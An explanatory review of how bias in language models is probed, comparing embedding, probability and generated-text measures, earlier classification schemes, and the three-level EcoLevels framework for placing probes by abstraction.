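# Levels of abstraction in probes for bias in language models

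## What a bias probe measures and why probes disagree

A bias probe tests whether a language model's representations or outputs differ by social group, such as gender, race or age. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Regulators have begun to ask for evidence of how models used in recruitment treat people. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which mandates annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act, which requires bias assessment of recruitment systems.

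Much of the research concerns gender-occupation bias, the stereotype that some jobs belong to men and others to women. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traces the topic from work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 through later models such as BERT and GPT-3. Probes have multiplied since then, and *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) lists two dozen for gender bias alone. It illustrates the resulting difficulty with the example of a researcher who wants to know whether a model could affect hiring. The researcher finds a study, *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4 linked "surgeon" with men and "nurse" with women. The researcher then finds *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which a model scored comparable résumés under men's and women's names with very little difference.

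The contrast is less sharp in the original data than in this summary. Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score résumés for ten occupations from 1 to 100 and changed only the name at the top. When the prompt asked how likely the model would be to invite the candidate to interview, women's names scored about 0.28 points lower than men's, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). Men's names scored higher in most conditions. The two studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

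The surgeon and nurse pairings support the claim that GPT-4 follows a gender stereotype when it matches people with jobs, but they do not show that a woman applying for a surgical post would fare worse. In the résumé test, which covered ten occupations and a few prompts, a candidate's gender made little difference to the scores GPT-3.5 gave. This does not establish that the model has no gender bias, because it might still treat men and women differently when it writes a résumé instead of scoring one.

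### Bias, construct, task and claim

Morehouse and colleagues define bias as a deviation from neutrality in either direction, so a hiring model that favors women is biased in the same sense as one that favors men. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 favored male candidates, while models from 2024 onward favored women or showed no gap. Social bias is the narrower case in which beliefs, attitudes or behavior favor or disfavor people according to a social category. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, use "bias" differently, to mean stereotypical associations, whether or not they disadvantage anyone.

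Neutrality also needs a reference point, and the choice can decide the result. For two identical résumés, the natural reference is an equal score. For a pronoun that refers to a nursing assistant, there are at least two candidates: an even gender split and the share of women in the job, which was 90 percent in the US labor data that Armstrong and colleagues used. A model that writes "she" nine times out of ten would match the workforce but be far from an even split.

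A construct is what a study is meant to measure, and a task is what the model has to do in the test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, describes how researchers turn a construct into a task, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for that claim. In the opening example, both studies are about the same construct, gender-occupation bias, but in one the model matches people with jobs and in the other it rates a résumé. A claim about hiring needs an argument that the task resembles hiring, however large or highly significant the score is.

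### Four places to measure

Researchers can look for gender-occupation bias inside the model, in the probabilities it assigns to the next word, in its short answers, or in the longer texts it writes.

**Embeddings and hidden states.** A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its successive layers adjust these lists based on the surrounding words, and the adjusted lists are called hidden states. Both can be treated as positions in a space, so a researcher can compute whether "surgeon" is closer to "he" than to "she" without having the model produce any text.

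Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used hidden states to ask how competent a model takes its user to be. They averaged the hidden states for sentences in which a user sounds expert, did the same for sentences in which a user sounds like a beginner, and subtracted:

e = mean(h, expert sentences) − mean(h, novice sentences)

The vector e is a direction in the model's internal space, and a new prompt's expertise score is the projection of its last hidden state h onto that direction, E = h · e / ‖e‖. Each prompt was a work question from one of 20 professions, followed by a line in which the user gives a gender, race or other attribute, with or without an occupation. Fuentes and Mueller report that race and gender shifted E in cases where the reading level of the model's answers barely changed. The gender evidence needs care because they report no significant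 gender or race differences in the caption to their pooled results, while significant gaps appear within individual occupations.

They also tested whether the direction affects behavior. On a separate résumé task, adding e to the hidden states of the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. Deliberately shifting the hidden states along this direction can therefore change decisions, but this experiment doesn't establish whether the much smaller shifts that come from a user's gender do so too.

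The word "probe" has two meanings in work on hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to find out what information they contain, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. A bias probe is any test for group differences, and most bias probes don't use a classifier. Fuentes and Mueller's expertise score, for example, is a bias probe calculated by subtracting averages. A linear probe can be part of a bias probe, but its accuracy alone shows only that some information is present, and a model may contain information about gender without treating anyone differently.

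A probe's results also depend on its training labels. In one experiment, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) varies how often the label on a gender-neutral sentence matches the stereotype of the profession it mentions. The sentences cover 16 professions, including mechanic and nurse. When every label matches, a classifier can score perfectly by recognizing the profession, so its success reveals little about how the model handles gender.

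**Next-word probabilities.** Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could produce, and a single completed sentence doesn't show these probabilities. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) gave the open model Apertus-8B-Base the beginning of a sentence about a graduate who "wants to become a", with either a female name (such as Lisa) or a male name (such as Robert). Among the continuations the method selected for female names, "nurse" had a probability of about 18 percent and "teacher" about 16 percent. "Doctor" leaned moderately male, at 59.3 percent to 40.7, and the vaguer word "professional" leaned further, at 68.6 percent male.

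In a short-answer probe, the researcher records the model's choice and ignores the probabilities. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In one, a doctor phones a nurse "because she was late", and the model had to say who was late. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation stereotypically associated with the pronoun's gender.

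A model's short answer contains less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model always returns its most probable word, and a small change of wording moves "he" from 51 to 49 percent. The answer flips even though the probabilities have hardly changed. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) compared both measures on six open models and found that counts of chosen pronouns often exaggerated small shifts in this way. Its prompts concerned physical attributes such as long hair, so the size of the effect may differ for occupations. Counting pronouns may still be the right measure for claims about what users see, because users receive words rather than probabilities.

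A researcher can also request a whole document and examine how it portrays people. *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used free-form stories to study gender and occupation, because tightly structured prompts limit what a model's output can show. Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write résumés given only a name, then coded 320 of them by hand for details such as seniority and years of work. Résumés for women's names listed about 16 fewer months of experience than those for men's names (p = 0.022), and most of the engineering and computing jobs appeared on the men's résumés.

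This last result is a cleaner conflict than the one Morehouse and colleagues describe, because a difference between models cannot explain it. The same version of the same model, given the same 32 names, produced a gender gap of a fraction of a point when it scored résumés and a gap of more than a year when it wrote them. The units differ, so we can't say exactly how much larger the second gap is.

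### The human methods that probes copy

Many probes adapt methods that psychologists developed for people. One is self-report, in which a researcher asks for an opinion and records the answer. In a typical item from *Brief online implicit bias education increases bias awareness among clinical teaching faculty*, participants choose the statement that best describes them from a scale that includes strong, moderate and slight preferences for Black or White people, with equal liking in the middle. Such questions are easy to ask, and they measure what people are willing to state.

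Measures that rely on people's willingness to report their biases are vulnerable to social desirability, the tendency to give the answer others will approve of instead of the true one. Morehouse and colleagues suggest that it explains why 62 percent of White respondents report liking White and Black people equally even though large racial disparities persist in American schools, health care and courts. The inference is plausible but inconclusive, since disparities can also persist through institutions and inherited wealth. Which answers are desirable also depends on the culture. Where people feel free to disparage obesity, for instance, they may report that prejudice openly.

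The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is designed to get around the problem by recording speed. *Estimating Implicit and Explicit Gender Bias Among Health Care Professionals and Surgeons* describes the version for gender and career. Participants sort words as fast as they can, first with "male" and "career" on one side of the screen and "female" and "family" on the other, then with the pairings swapped. Someone who sorts faster under the first arrangement is taken to associate men more strongly with careers. The test doesn't ask for opinions about men or women, which leaves less room for a flattering answer.

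Bai and colleagues adapted this idea to language models. Their prompt lists words such as "physics" and "literature" and asks the model to write one of two group names after each. The method records these pairings but not reaction times, so it is indirect like the IAT but lacks the measurement that justifies the human test. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes. One of the models was GPT-4, which had correctly chosen "not enough info" for 98 percent of the unanswerable items on a standard benchmark of direct questions.

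Morehouse and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from training. Developers train models to avoid biased answers, and this training may affect responses to openly sensitive questions more than responses to indirect ones. The result looks like social desirability, although a model has no reputation to protect. Gao and Kreiss similarly found that models shifted from "he" toward "they" when a prompt included an added instruction or an explicit mention of gender. When they reworded prompts from two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed. Models may have learned that text resembling a fairness test tends to contain neutral pronouns. Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that models know when someone is testing them.

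### Why two probes can disagree

Guey and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison so far. They applied ten instruments for gender-occupation bias to the same ten models, among them GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight instruments detected bias. The other two detected almost none, because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The eight did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07, no better than chance (p = 0.83).

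The probes also disagreed on the direction of bias. On a scale where positive scores mean male-favoring or stereotyped output, free descriptions of people averaged +0.57, while a hiring test that forced a choice between two equal candidates averaged −0.37, in favor of women. Mistral Large had the most stereotyped score of the ten models on a pronoun test, +0.83, but scored exactly zero on the hiring test.

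Noise could explain why the instruments disagree. Each had only 12 to 40 items, and when Guey and colleagues split the items in half, most instruments did not rank the models consistently across the two halves. To test whether noise was the cause, they added six older or smaller models, which increased the variation between models. The reliability of the person-description test rose from 0.39 to 0.71, but agreement between instruments stayed at chance level, even among the six added models alone. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the instruments measure different things, which seems right, although a sample this small can rule out only strong agreement. They also rebuilt every instrument instead of running the original code, so some of the disagreement could come from the rebuilding.

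Probes disagree in the same way about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 of them. Six had no measurable gender lean on WinoGender, a test built on pronouns and occupations, but three of those six significantly preferred gender stereotypes on another benchmark, StereoSet.

The surgeon and résumé results have several possible explanations. The studies used different models, tasks and answer formats, and Morehouse and colleagues add that developers may have trained models with particular care on job materials. To organize such comparisons, they propose EcoLevels, a framework that sorts probes by level of abstraction, meaning how far a test is from a concrete use of the model. Association-level probes measure links between groups and attributes that researchers assume hold across tasks. Task-dependent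 decision probes have the model make a defined choice in a set, usually artificial, situation. Naturalistic output probes imitate a real user's request and examine the model's response. These levels do not correspond exactly to the four places of measurement, because a one-word answer can come from either a word-pairing exercise or a hiring decision.

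## Earlier ways of classifying bias probes

Researchers had several ways of classifying bias probes before EcoLevels. They have grouped probes by the data used to compute the score, the kind of harm, whether the probe tests a model or an application built on it, and whether its questions are openly about social groups. Every probe has a place in each of these schemes, so two researchers can label the same probe differently without disagreeing about its results.

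### Data that go into the score

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) is a survey that sorts metrics, the formulas that produce a bias score, by what they use from the model. Embedding-based metrics measure the distances between the model's internal vectors. Probability-based metrics use the probabilities that the model assigns to words, often in pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Generated text-based metrics use the text that the model writes, for example by counting which words appear near the terms for each group, having a second model rate the tone, or comparing the words with a list of insults.

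The classification shows which scores a researcher can compute with a given degree of access to the model. Someone with the complete model can compute all three kinds, while a customer of a commercial service may receive only text. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, could not run a next-word test on GPT-4 or Mixtral-8x7B because they could not get the probabilities from the providers, but they could still ask both models for stories.

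Gallegos and colleagues also separate the metric from the dataset, which many papers treat as one thing. CrowS-Pairs, for example, consists of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. It came with a formula for comparing the two sentences' probabilities, but other researchers have applied different formulas to the same pairs. A reported "CrowS-Pairs score" is therefore incomplete unless the paper names the formula. The survey's second classification divides datasets into counterfactual inputs, which are sets of sentences that differ only in the social group, and prompts, which are openings for the model to continue or questions for it to answer.

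The boundaries between the three kinds of metric are not always clear. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) renames the third class "prompt-based", although many probability-based tests also begin with a prompt. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) calls it "text-based" and includes BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, whose multiple-choice questions test whether a model fills gaps in a short story with a stereotype. But Gallegos and colleagues list multiple-choice questions among the uses of probability-based metrics. A BBQ question can belong to either class, depending on whether the researcher reads the probability of each option or records the model's answer.

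*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* also argues that text-based metrics represent bias in a model's output better than the other two kinds. That seems right for claims about what users read, but the scoring can still be flawed. Gallegos and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English. A bias score that relies on such a classifier may measure the classifier's bias along with the model's.

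### The type of harm

Gallegos and colleagues separately sort social bias by the harm it does. Representational harms are demeaning or subordinating attitudes toward a group, and the survey lists seven: derogatory language, worse system performance for some groups or dialects, erasure, exclusionary norms, misrepresentation, stereotyping and toxicity. Allocational harms are unequal distributions of resources or opportunities. They include direct discrimination, in which group membership changes the outcome, and indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral factor is a proxy for group membership.

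This scheme classifies bias probes by who could be hurt and how. Associating "surgeon" with men is stereotyping, a representational harm, while lowering women's scores in résumé screening is direct discrimination, an allocational harm. A stereotype can also contribute to allocational harm by influencing who gets a job.

The same test can reveal more than one kind of harm. Gallegos and colleagues note that pronoun tests such as WinoBias, whose sentences each mention two occupations and a pronoun, mainly assess stereotypes about gender and work. The same sentences can also show unequal performance, if a model resolves male pronouns more accurately than female ones. A model that defaults to "he" when unsure reinforces an exclusionary norm. Researchers therefore have to state which of these harms they mean to measure, and Gallegos and colleagues complain that much of the literature fails to specify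 who is harmed or why the behavior is harmful.

The survey by Gallegos and colleagues also defines social bias more narrowly than Morehouse and colleagues do, as disparate treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". Under this definition, a researcher who finds that a hiring model favors women would have to argue that the gap arises from such an asymmetry before calling the model biased, whereas Morehouse and colleagues count a deviation in either direction as bias.

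### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

The most common older distinction is between intrinsic measures, which are taken on the model itself, and extrinsic measures, which are taken on its performance of a task. Researchers already used these terms for tests of how well word embeddings capture meaning when Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) applied them to bias in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

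Their study used static word embeddings, such as those produced by word2vec, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Intrinsic metrics measure the geometry of those vectors. The usual one is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as male and female terms, are to two others, such as career and family terms. Extrinsic metrics measure differences in how well an application works for different groups. For example, an application in the study that identifies whom a pronoun refers to shows bias if it makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a farmer than when "he" does.

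Bias probes for static embeddings were easy to classify, because the embeddings and the application that used them could be tested separately. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained the embeddings, froze them, and then trained an application that used them as input, to find out whether a bias score for the embeddings predicted bias in the application. WEAT's inventors had built it to show that word vectors reproduce the associations people display in the Implicit Association Test. Later researchers used it to predict bias, a change that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute to "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Researchers who removed bias from embeddings assumed that applications would become fairer as a result, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this. They found no reliable correlation between bias metrics for embeddings and those for applications,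 although *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) later found moderate to high correlations for the pronoun task once both metrics measured the same bias.

The meaning of "intrinsic" widened with the next generation of models. BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, and they also predict words, so researchers could measure probabilities too. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) classes three tests as intrinsic. Only one of them measures distances between vectors. Another measures how much more probable a word such as "happy" becomes in a blank when the sentence mentions a particular group. The third, StereoSet, compares the likelihoods of different sentences, such as one that calls an Iranian man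 a terrorist and one that calls him hardworking. *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) also counts both the embedding space and the likelihood of predicted words as intrinsic.

A third meaning concerns the stage of training. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text and may then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller dataset for a particular job. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) use "intrinsic" for bias in the pre-trained model and "extrinsic" for bias that enters during fine-tuning. For instance, the pre-trained BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615 as the missing word in "___ is a doctor". To measure extrinsic bias, a researcher might fine-tune the model to predict people's professions from their biographies and compare its success rates for men and women.

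Here "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe where a bias comes from, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use them to describe what a researcher measures. The difference matters because a fine-tuned system inherits the pre-trained model's biases. As Cao and colleagues observe, an extrinsic score measures the combined system, so it can't show by itself which stage introduced the bias.

Classifying probes strictly by training stage can make a test of task performance count as intrinsic. Lum and colleagues describe a study by Ladhak and colleagues in which the "upstream" test had a pre-trained model complete a sentence about a named person's citizenship. The "downstream" test inserted a Japanese name into a French person's biography and checked whether a model fine-tuned for summarizing called the person Japanese. Both tests examine what a model writes. Likewise, Lum and colleagues note in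 the 2024 version of their paper that BBQ counts as intrinsic if it is run before fine-tuning. They add that the division by stage is hard to apply to current practice, since people often give a general-purpose model instructions in the prompt without training it further.

These three meanings overlapped in time, so a reader who meets the claim that "intrinsic measures do not predict real bias" has to check which measures the study used. Evidence about static word vectors may not apply to next-word probabilities in a chatbot.

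### One test in two classes

Lum and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt the distinction. Their example is a test that presents the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and adds up the probabilities of a set of male words ("he", "his", "boy") and a set of female words. The male share is

p(male) = P(male words) / [P(male words) + P(female words)]

Many papers call reading these probabilities from the model an intrinsic test. A researcher could also estimate p(male) by having the model continue the sentence thousands of times, keeping the continuations that begin with a gendered word, and calculating the proportion that begin with a male one. This looks like an extrinsic test of generated text, but the proportion approaches p(male) as the number of continuations grows. If p(male) is 0.60, an estimate from 10,000 gendered continuations will typically be off by about half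 a percentage point.

The argument holds only if the model samples words at their original probabilities. Many systems instead sharpen the distribution or discard unlikely words, so the count approaches the altered probabilities. If the system always returns its most probable word, repeating the test adds no information. The two procedures can therefore give different results in practice, but because of the sampling settings, not the content of the test.

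The equivalence also works in the other direction. A researcher can score a test that depends on a one-word answer by reading the probabilities of the possible answers. For longer text, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In principle, a model's probabilities determine how often it will write a bedtime story about a male nurse. Nobody could add up the probabilities of every possible story, so researchers have to sample. Lum and colleagues conclude that in many cases the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluations depends more on how an evaluation is implemented than on its content.

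This conclusion holds for probabilities and text, and it also makes the corresponding distinction in the classification by Gallegos and colleagues less sharp. It doesn't extend to embeddings, because the distance between two internal vectors is not the frequency of any output, so sampling can't recover it.

Gallegos and colleagues reject the intrinsic-extrinsic distinction as a way to sort metrics because most metrics can measure bias either before or after fine-tuning. They still use the distinction to describe models. Lum and colleagues instead suggest a spectrum from the embedding space to the final use of a fully trained model, but they concede that many evaluations are hard to place on it.

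### Implicit and explicit bias

Psychologists call a measure explicit when people report their own attitudes, and implicit when the researcher infers attitudes from another task, such as the Implicit Association Test. Bai and colleagues applied these terms to language models, with direct questions as the explicit measure and word pairings as the implicit one.

Other researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" differently. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) calls derogatory language, stereotyping, erasure and similar harms explicit because they are easy to identify, and describes most existing research as concerned with them. Morehouse and colleagues, by contrast, find that most probes follow the implicit measures of psychology. The two descriptions are compatible because they use different criteria. StereoSet is explicit by the first standard because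 it tests for stereotypes, and implicit by the second because it does not involve asking the model for an opinion.

Morehouse and colleagues have two objections to applying the terms to models. The first is that a model learns from text by many people, some of whom hold a stereotype and some of whom reject it, so its responses to different prompts may reflect different parts of that text. By contrast, when a person claims to like two groups equally but sorts words in a biased way, both results come from the same individual, so a psychologist can ask how that person's stated and unstated attitudes are related.

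Their other objection is that models have no clear gradation of control. People do a speeded sorting task under time pressure, so their responses can be treated as less controlled than their answers to a questionnaire. A language model is under no such pressure, and it produces its answers to a pairing exercise by the same process as a considered opinion.

This second objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models choose among gambles almost completely rationally when they reason step by step, and erratically when they don't. Models may therefore have something like a difference between quick and deliberate answers. But a researcher would have to vary the reasoning to measure it, which a word-pairing exercise doesn't do.

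Morehouse and colleagues propose replacing the psychological terms with "direct" and "indirect" probes. A direct probe asks openly about a group or an attitude, for example whether men are better at science. An indirect probe infers bias from responses to some other request, as the word-pairing exercise does. These terms are unrelated to direct and indirect discrimination, and they describe only the design of a test, not what goes on inside the model. Directness is a matter of degree, though. Gao and Kreiss changed bias scores by making gender more prominent in the prompt without asking about gender.

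There is still a case for the older vocabulary, because it implies a testable prediction that direct questions and indirect tasks will give different results where social pressure favors one answer. Bai and colleagues found that pattern. The words "direct" and "indirect" describe the two kinds of test but give no reason to expect different results. Ku and colleagues, who include Bai, also argue that outsiders who can't inspect a commercial model's internal states must infer its processes from behavior, as psychologists did with mental processes before they could observe the brain. Ku and colleagues list the discovery of hidden associations among the methods that suit this situation.

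A broader objection is that human psychology is the wrong basis for testing machines. Models learn by predicting text, which can produce errors with no obvious human counterpart. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary writing. A word-pairing test could be distorted in a similar way if one group name appears more often than the other next to the listed words.

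Morehouse and colleagues reply that many bias probes already apply human tests directly, and that the social sciences have faced similar difficulties in studying bias in people. On this view, a researcher who adapts the Implicit Association Test should also learn from decades of argument about what it measures. This is a persuasive reason to borrow methods and cautions, but a much weaker reason to use the word "implicit", since a psychologist's advice about whether a score supports a claim is useful even if models have no attitudes.

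### Realism and the choice of a probe

None of these schemes separates artificial tests from realistic ones. The table applies the schemes to five tests of gender-occupation bias, assuming the researcher records the model's written answer in the last three.

| Test | Data used | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Direct or indirect | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from "surgeon" to "he" in static word vectors | Embeddings | Intrinsic | Indirect | Stereotyping |
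| Probability of "he" after "accountant is" | Probabilities | Depends on the definition | Indirect | Stereotyping |
| Deciding whether "she" is the doctor or the nurse | Generated text | Extrinsic | Indirect | Stereotyping |
| Writing a letter of recommendation | Generated text | Extrinsic | Indirect | Stereotyping |
| Scoring résumés under different names | Generated text | Extrinsic | Indirect | Direct discrimination |

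The pronoun question and the letter of recommendation have the same labels in every column, although people ask models to write such letters and hardly anyone outside a research project asks one to solve a pronoun puzzle about a doctor and a nurse. Lum and colleagues criticize BBQ for the same reason. People often use language models to answer questions, but few would ask one to guess, from almost no information, whether a generic girl or boy is better at math. Lum and colleagues also point out that studies of intrinsic measures had implicitly treated extrinsic tests like these as the gold standard. An intrinsic measure could predict the results of these tests perfectly and still reveal little about ordinary use.

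The schemes also give limited help to someone who has a claim in mind and needs a probe to support it. The researcher interested in hiring can find out which scores are computable and which harm to name, but may still have a dozen tests to choose from. Several of the papers add advice. Gallegos and colleagues recommend that researchers not rely on embedding or probability metrics alone, and that they also test the intended application. Delobelle and colleagues would avoid embedding-based metrics altogether. Cao and colleagues come nearest to a rule for choosing, since they recommend the metric closest to the application, but they do not explain how to judge closeness. For example, they do not say whether a test that scores résumés one at a time is close enough to a recruiter's use of a model to compare and summarize a whole pool of applicants.

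## Placing a probe at one of three levels of abstraction

Cao and colleagues advised researchers to use the metric closest to the application but did not explain how to judge closeness. EcoLevels provides a scale for doing so. Morehouse and colleagues designed the framework to help researchers choose probes, reconcile conflicting results and predict when a bias will reach users. It sorts probes by their level of abstraction, which a reader can usually determine from the probe alone. The framework's other criterion, ecological validity, also depends on the research question. For example, a word-pairing exercise is a poor imitation of hiring, but it may suit a study of which stereotypes a model has learned.

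### The three levels and the reasons for them

Association-level probes measure what Morehouse and colleagues call "semantic relationships that persist across tasks". A researcher who finds that a model links "surgeon" with men in one task assumes that the link will appear in others. These links can be attitudes, which are evaluations of a group as good or bad, or stereotypes, which are specific beliefs about a group, such as that men are better at math. Morehouse and colleagues recommend this level for questions about bias in the data behind a model, because such questions are not tied to a particular use.

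Task-dependent decision probes test for bias in a specific decision-making context. They need a separate level because the result may depend on the decision. A model that links surgeons with men might still choose fairly between two surgeons if the prompt describes their qualifications, because it can then use information other than gender. It might also choose fairly in one setting and unfairly in another. If a decision probe finds a gap between groups, the gap is therefore evidence about that decision, and a researcher needs a further argument to extend the finding to other decisions.

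Naturalistic output probes mimic what real users do. For example, a researcher might ask the model for a letter of recommendation, as a user would, and examine the letter. Many of the decision probes at the previous level pose questions no user would ask, so a biased answer may never reach anyone. Morehouse and colleagues observe that harm to users motivates much of this research, and they recommend naturalistic probes for questions about real-world risk.

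The levels also reflect the correspondence principle from social psychology, which holds that a measure predicts something better when the two are equally general or equally specific. A person's general opinion of exercise, for example, only weakly predicts whether they will go running tomorrow morning. By analogy, a general link between men and surgery should only weakly predict how a model writes a particular letter. However, the principle comes from research on people, and whether it holds for language models is an empirical question.

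The three levels form a continuum, and a small edit can move a probe along it. Morehouse and colleagues demonstrate this by editing a word-pairing exercise from Bai and colleagues, which they class as an association-level probe. The original prompt asks the model to pick a word, with no context. The edited prompt asks it to pick a person to hire, which is closer to a question about unequal outcomes in hiring but still far from anything a recruiter would type. Probes at the same level can therefore differ considerably in how closely they resemble real use, and a probe near a boundary may have more in common with a probe just across it than with others at its own level.

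### Tests on embeddings and hidden states

EcoLevels covers only probes that can be given to a model as prompts. The original Word Embedding Association Test uses no prompt, so it falls outside the three levels. When it is adapted as a prompt, as in Bai and colleagues' word-pairing exercise, it belongs at the association level.

The adaptation changes what the researcher measures. A pairing is a response, and training against biased answers may have affected it. The pairings may therefore be neutral even if the distances between the vectors are biased, so evidence that one version is valid is not automatically evidence that the other is.

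To place tests on representations, a reader can add a fourth level below association. Static word vectors fit there easily because they do not depend on a task. Hidden states are harder to place because they depend on the prompt, which can be as realistic as the researcher likes. Fuentes and Mueller, for example, took an internal measurement, but their prompts were work questions that resembled ordinary requests.

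*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for such extensions. It uses the same neutral prompts to measure both the information about gender in a language model's internal representations and the gender bias in its output. It measures both because tests of output alone cannot show whether alignment, the training that teaches a model to behave acceptably, has changed the representations. Since the prompts are identical, their wording cannot explain a difference between the two results. As the title indicates, alignment reduced the bias in the output but not in the representations.

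A probe of hidden states needs two labels, one for where the researcher measured and one for how realistic the request was, as in "hidden states, naturalistic prompt". If a study compares hidden states from sentence fragments with letters written for realistic requests, it changes both at once, and the reader cannot tell which change produced the difference.

### A procedure for placing a probe

Sentence completions are among the hardest probes to place, and Morehouse and colleagues use them to show which features separate the levels: an implied task, a defined task and real-world context. A task is implied when the model has to infer it from the form of the prompt, such as an unfinished sentence. It is defined when the prompt states what to decide or produce. Real-world context describes the situation in which someone wants the response.

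One prompt can have several of these features. For example, a request for a letter of recommendation has both a defined task and real-world context, so a reader who checked only for a defined task would place it at too abstract a level. The checks below avoid this error by starting with the most concrete level.

1. Write out the whole prompt, including instructions and answer options, and note what the researcher records. If there is no prompt, the probe falls outside the three levels.
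2. Ask whether a real user could plausibly send this prompt and want the kind of response it requests. If so, the probe belongs to naturalistic output.
3. If not, ask whether the prompt describes a situation and defines a choice to be made in it. If it does, the probe is a task-dependent decision.
4. If the task is only implied, or the instructions merely ask the model to link words, the probe belongs to the association level.

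The last step mentions instructions because of the word-pairing exercise. Its prompt contains an explicit instruction, yet Morehouse and colleagues class it as association and describe its language as context-neutral. A decision probe evidently needs both an instruction and a situation in which the model can decide.

The table shows three prompts written to test whether a model assumes a surgeon is a man. For each prompt, the model completes a text and the researcher looks for the surgeon's gender in the completion.

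| Prompt | What the researcher records | Deciding feature | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The surgeon finished the operation, and then" | Whether the text continues with "he" or "she" | Implied task | Association |
| "Emily and James work at a clinic. One is a surgeon and the other is a nurse. Complete the sentence with one name: The surgeon is" | The name | Defined task | Task-dependent decision |
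| "Please finish this announcement for our clinic's website: We are delighted to welcome our new surgeon, Dr. Clark." | The pronouns used for Dr. Clark | Real-world context | Naturalistic output |

The bare fragment about the operation belongs at the association level because hardly anyone would send it to a chatbot and it poses no choice. The version with Emily and James is equally unlikely as a request, but it has a defined task because it sets up a situation and tells the model what to decide. The website announcement counts as naturalistic output because a clinic's office manager could easily ask for it and use the result. It also contains an instruction, but the test for realism comes before the test for a defined task.

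Suppose a model writes "he" after the fragment, chooses James, and then uses "she" for Dr. Clark in the website announcement. Differences between the prompts other than their level could explain this result, including their length and how obviously they are about gender. Gao and Kreiss found that the prominence of gender can change the score, and the choice between Emily and James looks much more like a fairness test than the announcement does. To attribute a difference to the level, a researcher would need several wordings at each one, including some decision prompts that do not look like tests.

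The example also shows why a label should apply to a complete probe. All three rows have the same topic and stereotype, and only the request changes, so a name such as "the surgeon test" would not tell a reader which level the researcher had used. The same problem arises with published benchmarks, since researchers often reuse a dataset's sentences with new instructions.

### The published table of 24 probes

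A table in the preprint by Morehouse and colleagues sorts 24 probes for gender bias by level, with 12 at the association level, 5 among task-dependent decisions and 7 among naturalistic outputs. The table covers a selection of probes, so these counts do not estimate how much research takes place at each level.

The association level includes the pronoun test WinoBias, the sentence-comparison test StereoSet, and BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. A model continues each BOLD opening, and researchers examine the continuations for differences between groups. The output is free text, as in a realistic test, but the prompt is a fragment with an implied task. The procedure above therefore puts BOLD at the same level as the published placement.

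The task-dependent decisions include BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, and BiasInBios, in which a model predicts people's professions from their biographies. Both define a choice and give the model some information for making it. CrowS-Pairs is also at this level.

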